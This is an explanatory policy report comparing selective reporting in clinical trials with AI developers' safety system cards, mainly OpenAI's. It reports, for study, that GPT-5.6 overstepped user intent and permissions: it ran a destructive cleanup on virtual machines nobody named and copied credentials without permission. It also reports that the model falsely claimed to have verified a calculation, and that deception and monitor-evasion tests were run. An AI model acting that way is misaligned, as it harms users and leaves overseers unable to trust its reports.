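Only 13 trials (19%) left out a primary outcome altogether. Many of the discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes. Authors correctly reported 55% of secondary outcomes, compared with 76% of primary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

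Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The team also posted all its data, and readers found two errors among the 756 discrepancies the team had listed.

### Antidepressant trials that went missing

Sometimes a whole trial is never published in a journal, which is one form of publication bias. A company seeking US approval for a new drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, so the FDA's files include trials that journals never published.

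In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared those files with the journal literature on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

| FDA's view of the trial | Published with the same conclusion | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
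| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journal articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. The drugs' average benefit over a placebo also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Researchers had accurately published all 15 positive trials but only seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, they had accurately published 11% of negative trials, slightly more than the three in 36 from the original count. The published articles still overstated the newer drugs' benefit, but by about half as much in absolute terms as for the older drugs.

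The list of trials suggests that registration helped trials get published. All 22 trials in a public register reached a journal, but only two of the eight unregistered trials did. The numbers are small, and the unregistered trials may have differed in other ways, such as age. Registration didn't guarantee an accurate article, because two of the registered trials appeared in a publication that made negative results look positive.

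### Heart trials before and after registration

The US government opened its public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2005, leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Registration leaves a dated record of the planned outcomes, so anyone can later see whether the researchers changed them.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

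Kaplan and Irvin suspected that earlier researchers had been freer to measure many outcomes and present the most successful as the main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If they had been able to present those outcomes as their main results, roughly half of the later trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier rate. Such benefits can arise by chance alone, since a trial of a useless drug with 20 unrelated outcomes has about a 40% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one.

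But the drop from 57% to 8% probably overstates what registration did. According to Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, so their organisers could not have used the new register at the outset. The types of outcome measured also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were improvements in measurements such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. By a rough count, only four of the 25 later trials used such measurements.

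That change doesn't explain the whole decline, because seven of the 14 earlier trials that counted events such as deaths and strokes succeeded, compared with one of 21 later ones. Better standard care or a shortage of good new drugs could explain some of the rest. Large trials also often fail to show a significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

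### A reporting law with few penalties

In 2007, Congress required sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov for most drug and medical device trials after the earliest stage, normally within a year of completion. The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day.

*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that compliance was poor and not improving. By September 2019, sponsors should have posted results for 4,209 trials. They had met the deadline for 41% and posted nothing for 1,523 (36%), according to Health Exec's *More than half of clinical studies fail to post results*.

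The FDA (2026) has since put the share of missing results at 29.6%. This figure comes from a different set of trials, so it isn't firm evidence of improvement. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

The FDA has seldom gone beyond reminding sponsors to publish trial results. By April, it had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). The agency's list showed no fines for the previous five years (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). The latest letters went to Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

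A sponsor that posts its results a year late could in theory owe about $3.65 million per trial, but it can reasonably expect to owe nothing. Yet most sponsors eventually post their results, so fines can't be the only reason they comply.

### How a lawsuit over paroxetine exposed Avandia

The closest parallel to the reanalysis of an AI developer's safety results began in June 2004, when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) over paroxetine, an antidepressant it sold as Paxil. Spitzer alleged that GSK had run at least five trials in children and teenagers, published only one and misled doctors about the rest. GSK denied wrongdoing, but that August it agreed to pay $2.5 million and to post summaries of its trial results online for paroxetine and its other drugs.

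Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic later used the posted summaries to study rosiglitazone (Avandia), a GSK diabetes drug with sales of roughly $3 billion a year. They added published articles and FDA documents, then pooled the results of 42 trials, with 27,847 patients, in a meta-analysis. Most of the trials were too small or too short to detect a change in heart attack risk on their own.

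Nissen and Wolski published their result in May 2007. They estimated that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98% higher, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs. The estimated odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 64% higher, but the interval ran from 2% lower to 174% higher, so that increase could more easily have been due to chance.

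### Why statisticians disagreed about 158 heart attacks

The estimate for heart attacks was based on 158 cases. The table divides them among two large trials, DREAM and ADOPT, and all the smaller trials in which anyone had a heart attack.

| Trials | Heart attacks on rosiglitazone | Heart attacks in comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller trials | 44 of 10,285 (0.43%) | 22 of 6,106 (0.36%) |
| DREAM | 15 of 2,635 (0.57%) | 9 of 2,634 (0.34%) |
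| ADOPT | 27 of 1,456 (1.85%) | 41 of 2,895 (1.42%) |
| Simple total | 86 of 14,376 (0.60%) | 72 of 11,635 (0.62%) |

Patients on rosiglitazone had more heart attacks in each of the first three rows but slightly fewer in the simple total. ADOPT causes the reversal because it followed patients for years, so more of them had heart attacks, and it compared rosiglitazone with two other drugs, so it put twice as many patients in the comparison column. Someone who merely added up the posted numbers would have concluded that the drug was harmless. Nissen and Wolski avoided this error by comparing patients only within each trial and then combining the comparisons.

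Nissen and Wolski's method was also open to challenge because it gives no weight to trials in which nobody had a heart attack, where the odds ratio is zero divided by zero. Other methods keep such trials by adding a small artificial number of events to each group, which tends to pull the estimate towards no difference. The choice of method matters because trials without events were common. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* reports that, in a later set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, 15 had no major cardiovascular event in any group and another 21 had events in only one group.

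Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, warned that results can vary substantially with such choices when events are this rare. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the increase in heart attacks was no longer significant under other corrections, which it calls arguably more appropriate. But it adds that the meta-analyses all leaned towards a higher risk. Statisticians therefore disagreed more about how confident to be than about the direction of the evidence.

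Nissen and Wolski's paper can hardly have surprised GSK. In 2006 the company had given the FDA its own analysis of patients' records from 42 trials, in which the estimated risk of heart problems caused by poor blood flow was about 31% higher on rosiglitazone. The paper brought a similar warning to doctors, patients and lawyers.

### What happened to Avandia afterwards

In July 2007, FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems, though most favoured keeping it on the market. The FDA then strengthened the drug's warning. In September 2010, European regulators suspended the drug and the FDA restricted it to patients who had few alternatives. Thousands of patients sued, and GSK settled many of their claims.

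GSK's $3 billion settlement with the US government in 2012 also covered its promotion of paroxetine and another antidepressant. The criminal charge over Avandia was for failing to report safety data to the FDA, not for anything GSK had posted online.

Later evidence was more favourable to the drug. RECORD, a trial of 4,447 patients that GSK had run to study heart risks, reported in 2009. It found more heart failure on rosiglitazone but no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths or hospital admissions. Critics pointed out that doctors and patients knew who was taking each drug, which could have affected the events they reported. At the FDA's request, researchers at Duke University independently reviewed the records and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in November 2013 and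 the remaining special requirements in 2015.

In 2020, Joshua Wallach and colleagues revisited the question using individual patients' records, which GSK had by then made available for 33 trials. In most of the trials they could check against GSK's earlier summaries, the records contained more heart attacks than the summaries. They estimated an odds ratio of 1.17 for heart attack (interval 0.92 to 1.51) and 1.54 for heart failure. When they added trials for which they had only summaries, the figure for heart attack fell to 1.09. The best estimate is therefore well below 1.43, though a modest increase in heart attacks remains possible.

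GSK posted these trial results only after a state had sued it for hiding others. Outsiders then combined the posted results, and the company lost most of its sales of a very profitable product over an estimate that later shrank. A lawyer advising an AI developer could use this history to argue for publishing less, but GSK's guilty plea was for withholding data. GSK also gave outsiders more access afterwards, opening a system in 2013 through which researchers could request patients' records. This may not have been entirely its own choice, because by then it had made commitments on openness to the US government.

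### The reanalysis of Study 329

Study 329, the only paediatric trial of paroxetine that GSK had published by the time of Spitzer's suit, is a notorious case of outcome switching. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, funded the trial and enrolled 275 adolescents with depression. They took a placebo, paroxetine or an older antidepressant for eight weeks. A 2001 journal article by Martin Keller and colleagues described paroxetine as generally well tolerated and effective.

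The protocol listed two primary outcomes, both based on a standard depression scale, and paroxetine did not significantly outperform placebo on either. In their article, Keller and colleagues emphasized other outcomes with better results, including some that were not in the protocol.

In 2015, the *BMJ* published a reanalysis of the trial by Joanna Le Noury and colleagues, who used the original protocol and GSK's internal records. Patients' depression scores improved by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also counted 11 paroxetine patients with suicidal or self-harming thoughts or behaviour. The 2001 article had reported five, under the label "emotional lability".

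An AI developer could similarly hide a failure by filing it under a mild-sounding category, and outsiders could not count the cases again without the transcripts. Le Noury and colleagues had to use judgment in their coding too, and could check the detailed case records of only about a third of the patients. Two of them had also worked for plaintiffs' lawyers in cases over paroxetine, which is a reason to check their coding and shows how closely scientific reanalysis and litigation can overlap.

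### Scott Harkonen's press release

Prosecutors have rarely treated a favourable reading of trial data as a crime. One exception was the case of W. Scott Harkonen, chief executive of InterMune, which sold the drug Actimmune and hoped to show that it helped people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In 2002, a trial of 330 patients failed on its primary outcome, the time until a patient died or the disease got worse. Harkonen then asked for further analyses, and InterMune announced that the drug reduced deaths by 70% in patients with mild to moderate disease.

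| Patients | Deaths on Actimmune | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 of 162 (10%) | 28 of 168 (17%) |
| Mild to moderate disease | 6 of 126 (5%) | 21 of 128 (16%) |
| Severe disease | 10 of 36 (28%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |

The third row is the first row minus the second. Anyone who took the 70% figure seriously would also have had to ask whether Actimmune was killing the sickest patients. Both patterns could be due to chance, since they came from dividing a small number of deaths into groups after seeing the results.

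The figures in the press release were accurate, and InterMune disclosed in it that the primary outcome had missed statistical significance. The company did not explain that it had picked out the successful group after seeing the results. In 2007, InterMune stopped a larger trial because Actimmune did not prolong patients' lives. In 2009, a jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud but acquitted him of a separate charge over how InterMune had labelled the drug. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013, and President Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021.

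Many scientists thought the prosecution was dangerous because researchers often disagree about how to interpret subgroups. Companies take a legal risk when they dismiss a bad result because it isn't statistically significant, as in *Matrixx*, or promote a good one merely because it is, as in Harkonen's case. Neither case gives a company much reason to fear full disclosure. Prosecutors would have had a far weaker case if InterMune had added a sentence about when it chose the subgroup.

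### Why researchers and companies left results out

These comparisons are much better evidence that selection happened than of why it happened. Turner and colleagues could not tell in 2008 whether companies had failed to submit articles about the missing antidepressant trials or journals had rejected them. Journals prefer striking results, researchers need publications for their careers, and companies want to sell drugs. These motives would produce much the same gaps as a fear of lawsuits.

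Researchers seldom mention legal risk as a reason for not reporting results. Those who told Chan and colleagues why they had omitted results on a treatment's benefits most often cited a lack of statistical significance, clinical importance or space. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed*, a larger survey, found the same three reasons. Song, Loke and Hooper's 2014 review of surveys about unpublished studies found that the most common explanation was a lack of time or a low priority. People are unlikely to volunteer that they feared a lawsuit, and 42 of Chan's 49 respondents had wrongly denied leaving anything out. But most of the people surveyed were individual researchers, who face much less legal risk than a drug's manufacturer.

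That difference allows a rough test of the legal explanation. If fear of lawsuits were the main cause, companies should report less than universities and hospitals do, but they generally report more. In the United States, companies were more likely to meet the one-year deadline than sponsors that were neither companies nor government bodies, according to Health Exec. In France, registers held results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021 but only 21% of public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). Chan and colleagues likewise found no significant link between funding source and the degree of bias.

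Companies have compliance departments and must satisfy regulators, so they may report more trial results either despite their fear of lawsuits or because of it. The comparison also covers only whether results were reported at all, and a company can post a complete table while promoting the most favorable result in it. Still, hospitals and universities leave many results unreported even though they have far less to fear from product-liability lawsuits.

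People close to the industry disagree about why some sponsors don't report trial results. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" and mentioned their share prices. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who write about FDA compliance, accept that this may happen in a few cases but more often blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Two other lawyers told Al-Faruque that some sponsors don't know they have to report results, or forget. Lawyers who advise sponsors have an interest in offering innocent explanations, but these fit the poor reporting record of public hospitals fairly well.

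Companies have been more explicit when they object to sharing detailed data. They usually argue that outsiders could identify patients, that competitors could exploit trade secrets, and that incompetent or hostile researchers could raise false alarms. The last argument is close to a fear of reanalysis, and the Avandia case gives it some support. In 2013, AbbVie and InterMune sued to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing their trial documents, arguing mainly that the documents were commercially confidential. Both dropped their cases after agreeing on redactions.

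Academic researchers have similar worries. In 2012, Vinay Rathi and colleagues published a survey of 317 researchers who had led trials. About three-quarters supported a requirement to share anonymous data through repositories. They worried mainly about misuse of the data, the interests of researchers and funders, and the protection of patients.

Internal documents are better evidence of motive than surveys, and one survives from the paroxetine trials. In 1998, SmithKline Beecham staff discussed what to tell regulators about the disappointing results in adolescents. They wrote that adding a statement that the drug had not been shown to work would be "commercially unacceptable" because it would harm paroxetine's profile. A lawyer might have given the same advice to avoid lawsuits, and nobody could have told from comparing the protocol with the published article whether the company was worried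 about sales or lawsuits.

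## How to judge whether a safety report was selected to protect its author

AI developers rarely publish anything like a clinical trial protocol, but they publish a new system card every few months, and each card can serve as a rough plan for the next. Across four cards published between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI dropped several tests after bad results, some without giving a reason. However, fear of lawsuits does not explain the overall pattern well, because OpenAI kept reporting on self-harm, which is the subject of many lawsuits against it.

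### A checklist for outside readers

1. Save dated copies of the developer's last two or three reports and list every metric in them. Mark any that the developer dropped, redefined, merged with another or replaced with a sentence.
2. Find out when the developer set each threshold. A limit that appears in an earlier report is worth much more than one that first appears beside the result it judges.
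3. Work out how many test cases lie behind each percentage and how far chance could move it.
4. Look for an outside evaluator's result on the same model, and check that the test, the safeguards and the model version match.
5. List the risks that the developer's own framework names but the report doesn't measure.
6. For each gap, write down the most plausible innocent explanation and look for evidence against it.

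Dated copies matter because developers edit system cards after publishing them. OpenAI published its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) in August 2025 and in April 2026 added a section on monitoring the model's reasoning. Anyone reading the current version could easily think those results were there from the start. OpenAI also expanded the discussion of limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

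### Tests that disappeared from OpenAI's cards

The four cards cover OpenAI's main reasoning models: *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which introduced GPT-5.2; *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026); *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026); and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. OpenAI has since published cards for its GPT-6 models, so the comparison may not describe its current practice.

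| Test in the December card | What happened to it | Reason given with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Known tricks for getting past refusals | Replaced in March by a harder test with several rounds | The new test is more challenging and realistic |
| Deception when images are missing, tools are broken or coding tasks are impossible | Absent from March | None |
| False claims in typical conversations | Absent in March; back in April, using conversations that users had flagged | None for the gap |
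| Malicious instructions hidden in function calls | Absent in April; back in July with stronger attacks | None for the gap |
| Image requests about illicit activity and attack planning | Removed in April | Other tests cover these harms |
| Requests involving personal data | Absent by April | None |
| Hate and harassment, scored separately | Merged in July | The two overlapped |

Some of these changes look innocent. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97.5% on the old refusal test, even though OpenAI had already removed the examples that all its models handled safely. A test that nearly every model passes can't show which is safer. OpenAI also ran the older models on the replacement test. GPT-5.2 Thinking also scored 100% on both of the image tests that OpenAI later removed. OpenAI gave advance notice of one such retirement, writing in the GPT-5 card that its standard test of harmful requests no longer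 gave a useful signal and that it planned to stop publishing it.

The deception tests are harder to explain this way. OpenAI uses "deception" to mean that a model's answer misrepresents its reasoning or actions. In one test, it removed the images from questions about them and counted how often the model answered anyway. With strict instructions about answer format, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. On impossible coding tasks, the deception rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. In March, OpenAI reported deception only on a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where rates are much lower; GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate in real traffic had been 1.6%.

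OpenAI had some reason to distrust the old tests. Instructions such as "Only output an integer" left the model no room to say that an image was missing, and OpenAI described some of the coding behaviour as arguably benign. Ordinary conversations are also better for estimating how often users will be deceived. But OpenAI apparently still runs similar tasks. In July, it reported how well a monitor could spot GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on tasks with faulty tools and impossible coding problems. Calculating this requires counting the failures, but OpenAI doesn't give the failure rate in its discussion of the results.

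OpenAI was more open about dropping two other tests, "Anti-Scheming" and "Memory", which measure whether a monitor can detect certain behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. It published results showing that GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse on both than GPT-5 Thinking. Staff read the disputed cases and attributed much of the decline to faulty grading, and OpenAI said it would drop both tests until it had fixed them. It also admitted that it could not fully rule out another explanation for one of the results. In July it added three new tests of this kind but did not mention bringing back the old two.

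Readers should also notice which results a company rechecks. Across these cards, OpenAI attributes at least part of its poor results on refusals, self-harm images, hate and fabricated facts to problems with grading or data processing. Each explanation may be correct, but automated graders also pass replies that they should fail, and rechecking only the bad scores won't find those errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and a grader misses ten of them and wrongly flags ten safe ones. The reported total is 50, which is correct, but it falls to 40 if staff remove only the false alarms. OpenAI does sometimes conclude that a poor result is genuine, as it did in April after investigating two declines in how easily a monitor could follow the model's reasoning.

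The Raines had quoted a score for "self-harm/instructions", and in December OpenAI replaced that category and a companion one with a single self-harm score. The merger hid very little, even if it looks bad, because in the November card OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 Thinking nearly the same score on both, 95.0% and 95.8%. OpenAI combined its two categories for illicit behaviour at the same time.

### Scores that change between cards

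The merged self-harm score for GPT-5.1 Thinking was 93.7%, lower than either of the two scores it combined. Pooling the same answers could not have produced that result, so the model, the prompts or the grading must also have changed. OpenAI warns in each card that it retests the latest versions of older models and that their scores may vary slightly.

A model's score can differ by several points between cards. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 95.3% on violence in its own card and 87.7% in the April card. GPT-5.5 scored 84.6%, which is 10.7 points worse than the first figure but only 3.1 points worse than the second. In July, OpenAI advised against comparing scores from different cards because its policies, graders and data change. Readers should therefore compare models within the newest card and use older cards mainly to see what is no longer reported.

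Forecasts have the same problem. In April, OpenAI estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 conversation turns might violate its harassment policy. In July it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an apparent improvement of 85%. But the method had changed, and a like-for-like comparison predicted about the same overall level of disallowed content for both models. If a developer changes its method with every release, nobody can show that its forecasts were bad. OpenAI said its changes also made it infeasible to check the April estimates fairly, and promised to prioritise such checks in future.

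### Working out the number of cases

OpenAI's main tables of harmful requests don't show how many cases each test contains, but a reader can sometimes work it out from the scores. In the November card, three models scored 92.2%, 97.8% and 98.9% on extremism. If each score is a simple share of the same set of cases, the smallest possible set has 90 cases, and the models failed seven, two and one of them respectively.

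The set must have changed by April, since no whole number of passes out of 90 gives GPT-5.5's score of 92.5%. The three earlier models in that table scored 100%. OpenAI wrote that declines in "most categories" were not statistically significant, without naming the exceptions. If GPT-5.5 failed three of 40 cases and GPT-5.4 failed none, two equally safe models would show a gap that large by chance about 24% of the time. Seven failures in 93 cases would also give a score that rounds to 92.5%, but chance would produce that gap only about 1.4% of the time. Without the number of cases, readers can't tell whether the decline was probably real.

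### Thresholds set before and after the result

Publication dates can help show whether a developer picked a scoring formula to suit its results. In April, OpenAI began deducting points on HealthBench, its test of health advice, for long answers, which can score higher without being more useful. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's raw score was lower than GPT-5.5's (55.6 against 58.4), but its adjusted score was slightly higher (57.0 against 56.5). OpenAI had already published the formula in April and reported both scores each time, which is evidence against its having picked the formula to suit the July result.

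A biochemistry test in the April card is harder to check. OpenAI says it "pre-determined" that a 30% jump from one model to the next would warrant further investigation, but it doesn't say where it recorded this. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power per answer, scored 39.26%. OpenAI seems to mean 30 percentage points, in which case no model came close. If it meant a 30% relative increase, the threshold was about 40.3%, only a point above GPT-5.5 Pro's score.

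A developer may also stop mentioning a threshold it used before. In December, OpenAI wrote that all its models scored below both the expert consensus (54%) and the median expert (42%) on a test of fixing laboratory protocols. In April it mentioned only the 54%. A model may have passed the lower mark, or somebody may have just shortened the sentence, so a reader can check the accompanying chart. OpenAI had little to gain from hiding such a result, as it was already applying its safeguards for high biological risk.

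### Outside evaluators and unmeasured risks

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. The later version beat every human expert score on SecureBio's fixed-question tests. OpenAI's finding about laboratory protocols sounds less alarming, but it came from different tests, so both results could be right. SecureBio had not systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts plan remained "a critical biosecurity consideration". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found no broad increase in dangerous biological capabilities over a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse.

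OpenAI published these findings in its own card, which counts in its favour, but it also controlled the summary. Readers should look for the evaluator's own report where there is one.

OpenAI's framework puts biological and chemical weapons in a single category, but all four tests listed for it in the December card concern biological laboratory work. OpenAI says it prioritizes those tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses them as indicators for the whole category. That is a reasonable use of limited time, though it leaves readers with little direct evidence about chemical weapons.

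A gap that OpenAI admitted is more informative about legal motives. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI named emotional dependency and mental distress as problems it could not yet measure well and said it expected to share more soon. Microsoft's testers had also found room for improvement in how GPT-5 Thinking responded to people in distress. OpenAI published the missing scores in October 2025, two months after the Raines sued. The lawsuit may have hurried OpenAI or changed what it published, but it did not start the work, because OpenAI had announced its plan 19 days before the suit.

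The reporting schedule causes some gaps. Charnock and colleagues note that a report tied to a model's release may leave out internal uses that didn't contribute to that model. OpenAI's April and July cards do cover some internal use, in coding by its own staff.

### Why one good number is weak evidence

Suppose a developer runs five independent tests, and each has an even chance of looking good. The chance that all five look bad is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, so the developer will have at least one good result to publish about 97% of the time.

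The strength of a good result as evidence depends on how the developer chose it. Suppose a safe model has an 80% chance of doing well on each test and an unsafe one has a 50% chance. If the developer named one test in advance, a good result is 1.6 times as likely to come from the safe model. If it ran five tests and published only the best result, that result would be good 99.97% of the time for the safe model and 97% of the time for the unsafe one, so it is almost useless as evidence. Five good results out of five would be about ten times as likely from the safe model.

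Real tests overlap, which gives a developer fewer independent chances of a favorable result. But a developer can also choose among scoring rules, comparisons and denominators, so the number of chances may be higher than five.

### What each motive predicts

Once a reader has found an unexplained gap, the next problem is to work out why it is there.

| Motive | What tends to disappear | Evidence against it |
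|---|---|---|
| Legal caution | Bad scores and plain admissions where people are likely to sue | Similar cuts on subjects with no likely claimant |
| Security | Attack methods and details of defences, whatever the score | A missing percentage that would help no attacker |
| Competition | Training methods and other know-how | Full details of the method, but no result |
| Cost | Human trials and other expensive tests, whatever the score | A cheap automated test dropped after a bad result |
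| Marketing | Bad or dull results on any subject | Bad results given a prominent place |

Without internal records, which would be better evidence, the best way to separate legal caution from marketing is to compare how a developer reports equally bad results on different subjects. If it drops a poor self-harm score but keeps an equally poor score on something nobody is likely to sue over, legal caution becomes more plausible. A change in reporting can also point to legal caution if it comes soon after an unexpected suit or ruling and affects only the subject of that case. A security motive is more plausible if the developer gives the missing details to a regulator or a trusted tester, though a company worried about publicity might do the same.

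A single missing bad score is very weak evidence of legal caution, because marketing, cost or a faulty test could also explain it. Cautious wording is equally ambiguous, since scientists and defence lawyers both like to state limitations.

Simple legal caution doesn't explain OpenAI's cards well. The company moved its tests of mental health and emotional reliance to simulated long conversations, and it still reports scores for self-harm. The clearest unexplained removal is that of the deception tests, which have no obvious group of injured claimants. Marketing explains that removal better, but it doesn't explain the July card, which lawyers and marketers would both have had reason to object to. Near the top of that card, OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. It then describes the model running a destructive cleanup on virtual machines that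 the user hadn't named, copying login credentials without permission, and claiming to have verified a calculation when it knew it hadn't.

Legal caution may still be part of the explanation, because a company that fears being blamed for failing to test will test more. Developers might also publish evaluations to influence the law. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use evaluations to present themselves as the technical authorities and steer regulators towards voluntary standards. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this happens. If legal risk can explain both more reporting and less, any card will seem to confirm the theory unless the reader specifies beforehand which kind of risk should change which result.

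### How complete is safety reporting?

Several groups have measured how much developers report, but they counted different things.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' risk policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Much of the shortfall isn't due to impossible standards, because a company that adopted all of the group's best practices would have scored 54%. Some companies had weakened commitments without publishing a list of changes or a justification.

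Open models, which anyone can download, often come with less detailed documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability (how well people can understand the model's inner workings). *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the 500 most downloaded models. The amount of safety information on a card depended on who had made the model and had no meaningful relationship with the model's popularity.

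In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 results from AI tests of all kinds. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-test pairs, so the fourth step of the checklist is impossible for most published scores. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in set-up could account for many of these disagreements.

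A report can be complete without being rigorous. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone had tested for this. A developer could fill in every field with easy tests and vague warnings and score higher than one that published a single severe test in full.

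None of these studies isolates the effect of legal risk on what AI developers report, and no other published study appears to. Researchers could use California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers catastrophic risk but not most self-harm results, to check whether the same developers' reporting on the two subjects diverged afterward. They would have only a handful of companies to study, and the self-harm lawsuits were multiplying over the same months.

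## Protecting candid disclosure through privilege, safe harbours and confidential reporting

Lawmakers can make it safer for an AI developer to admit a bad test result. They can keep the developer's report confidential, which keeps it from the public but not necessarily from a court. They can create an evidentiary privilege, which keeps the report out of lawsuits. Or they can grant immunity, so that an injured person can't recover damages from the developer even with good evidence. All of these protections disadvantage other people, usually by denying them information or the right to sue.

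The table compares seven designs, four of them from outside AI.

| Design | What it protects | Against | Main condition | What others lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York filings | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | Public-records requests | None beyond filing | The public sees only anonymous totals |
| EU model reports | Developers' risk assessments | Release by officials | None beyond filing | The public sees a summary at most |
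| NASA aviation reports | Pilots and other individuals | Fines and licence suspensions | Prompt report of an unintentional violation | Some violations go unpunished |
| Patient safety privilege | Hospitals' analyses of their mistakes | Use in nearly all legal proceedings | Analysis prepared for a listed safety organisation | Injured patients lose the analysis |
| State environmental audit privilege | Companies' audit reports | Use in lawsuits and enforcement | Usually prompt correction | Neighbours and regulators lose evidence |
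| Federal Rule of Evidence 407 | Later repairs | Use as proof of fault or defect | Repair made after the injury | Jurors may not hear about the repair |
| RISE Act (proposed) | Developers whose AI misleads a professional | Civil liability | Published model documentation | Injured clients can't sue the developer |

### Confidential filings in California and New York

Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state exempts these summaries and developers' incident reports from its Public Records Act, so journalists can't get them through a records request. The Legislature also told the office to let only staff with "a specific need to know" see the summaries.

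California officials may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The New York State Senate's RAISE Act lets the state's oversight office share summaries of internal risk as well, and requires it to consider sending them to the attorney general, who can seek penalties under the act. A developer that candidly reports a weakness to the New York office may therefore be disclosing it to the official who can sue the developer. The office can also impose further publication requirements by regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, so some information that is now confidential may later become public.

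Neither state protects these documents in a lawsuit. Both acts preserve existing rights and remedies, and California's Public Records Act doesn't limit discovery, so a plaintiff can request the developer's copy. Pao and colleagues warn that investors could compare such filings with a company's public statements. They also point to a new Connecticut law that requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymised internal warnings about catastrophic risk. Those summaries could help prove what the directors knew.

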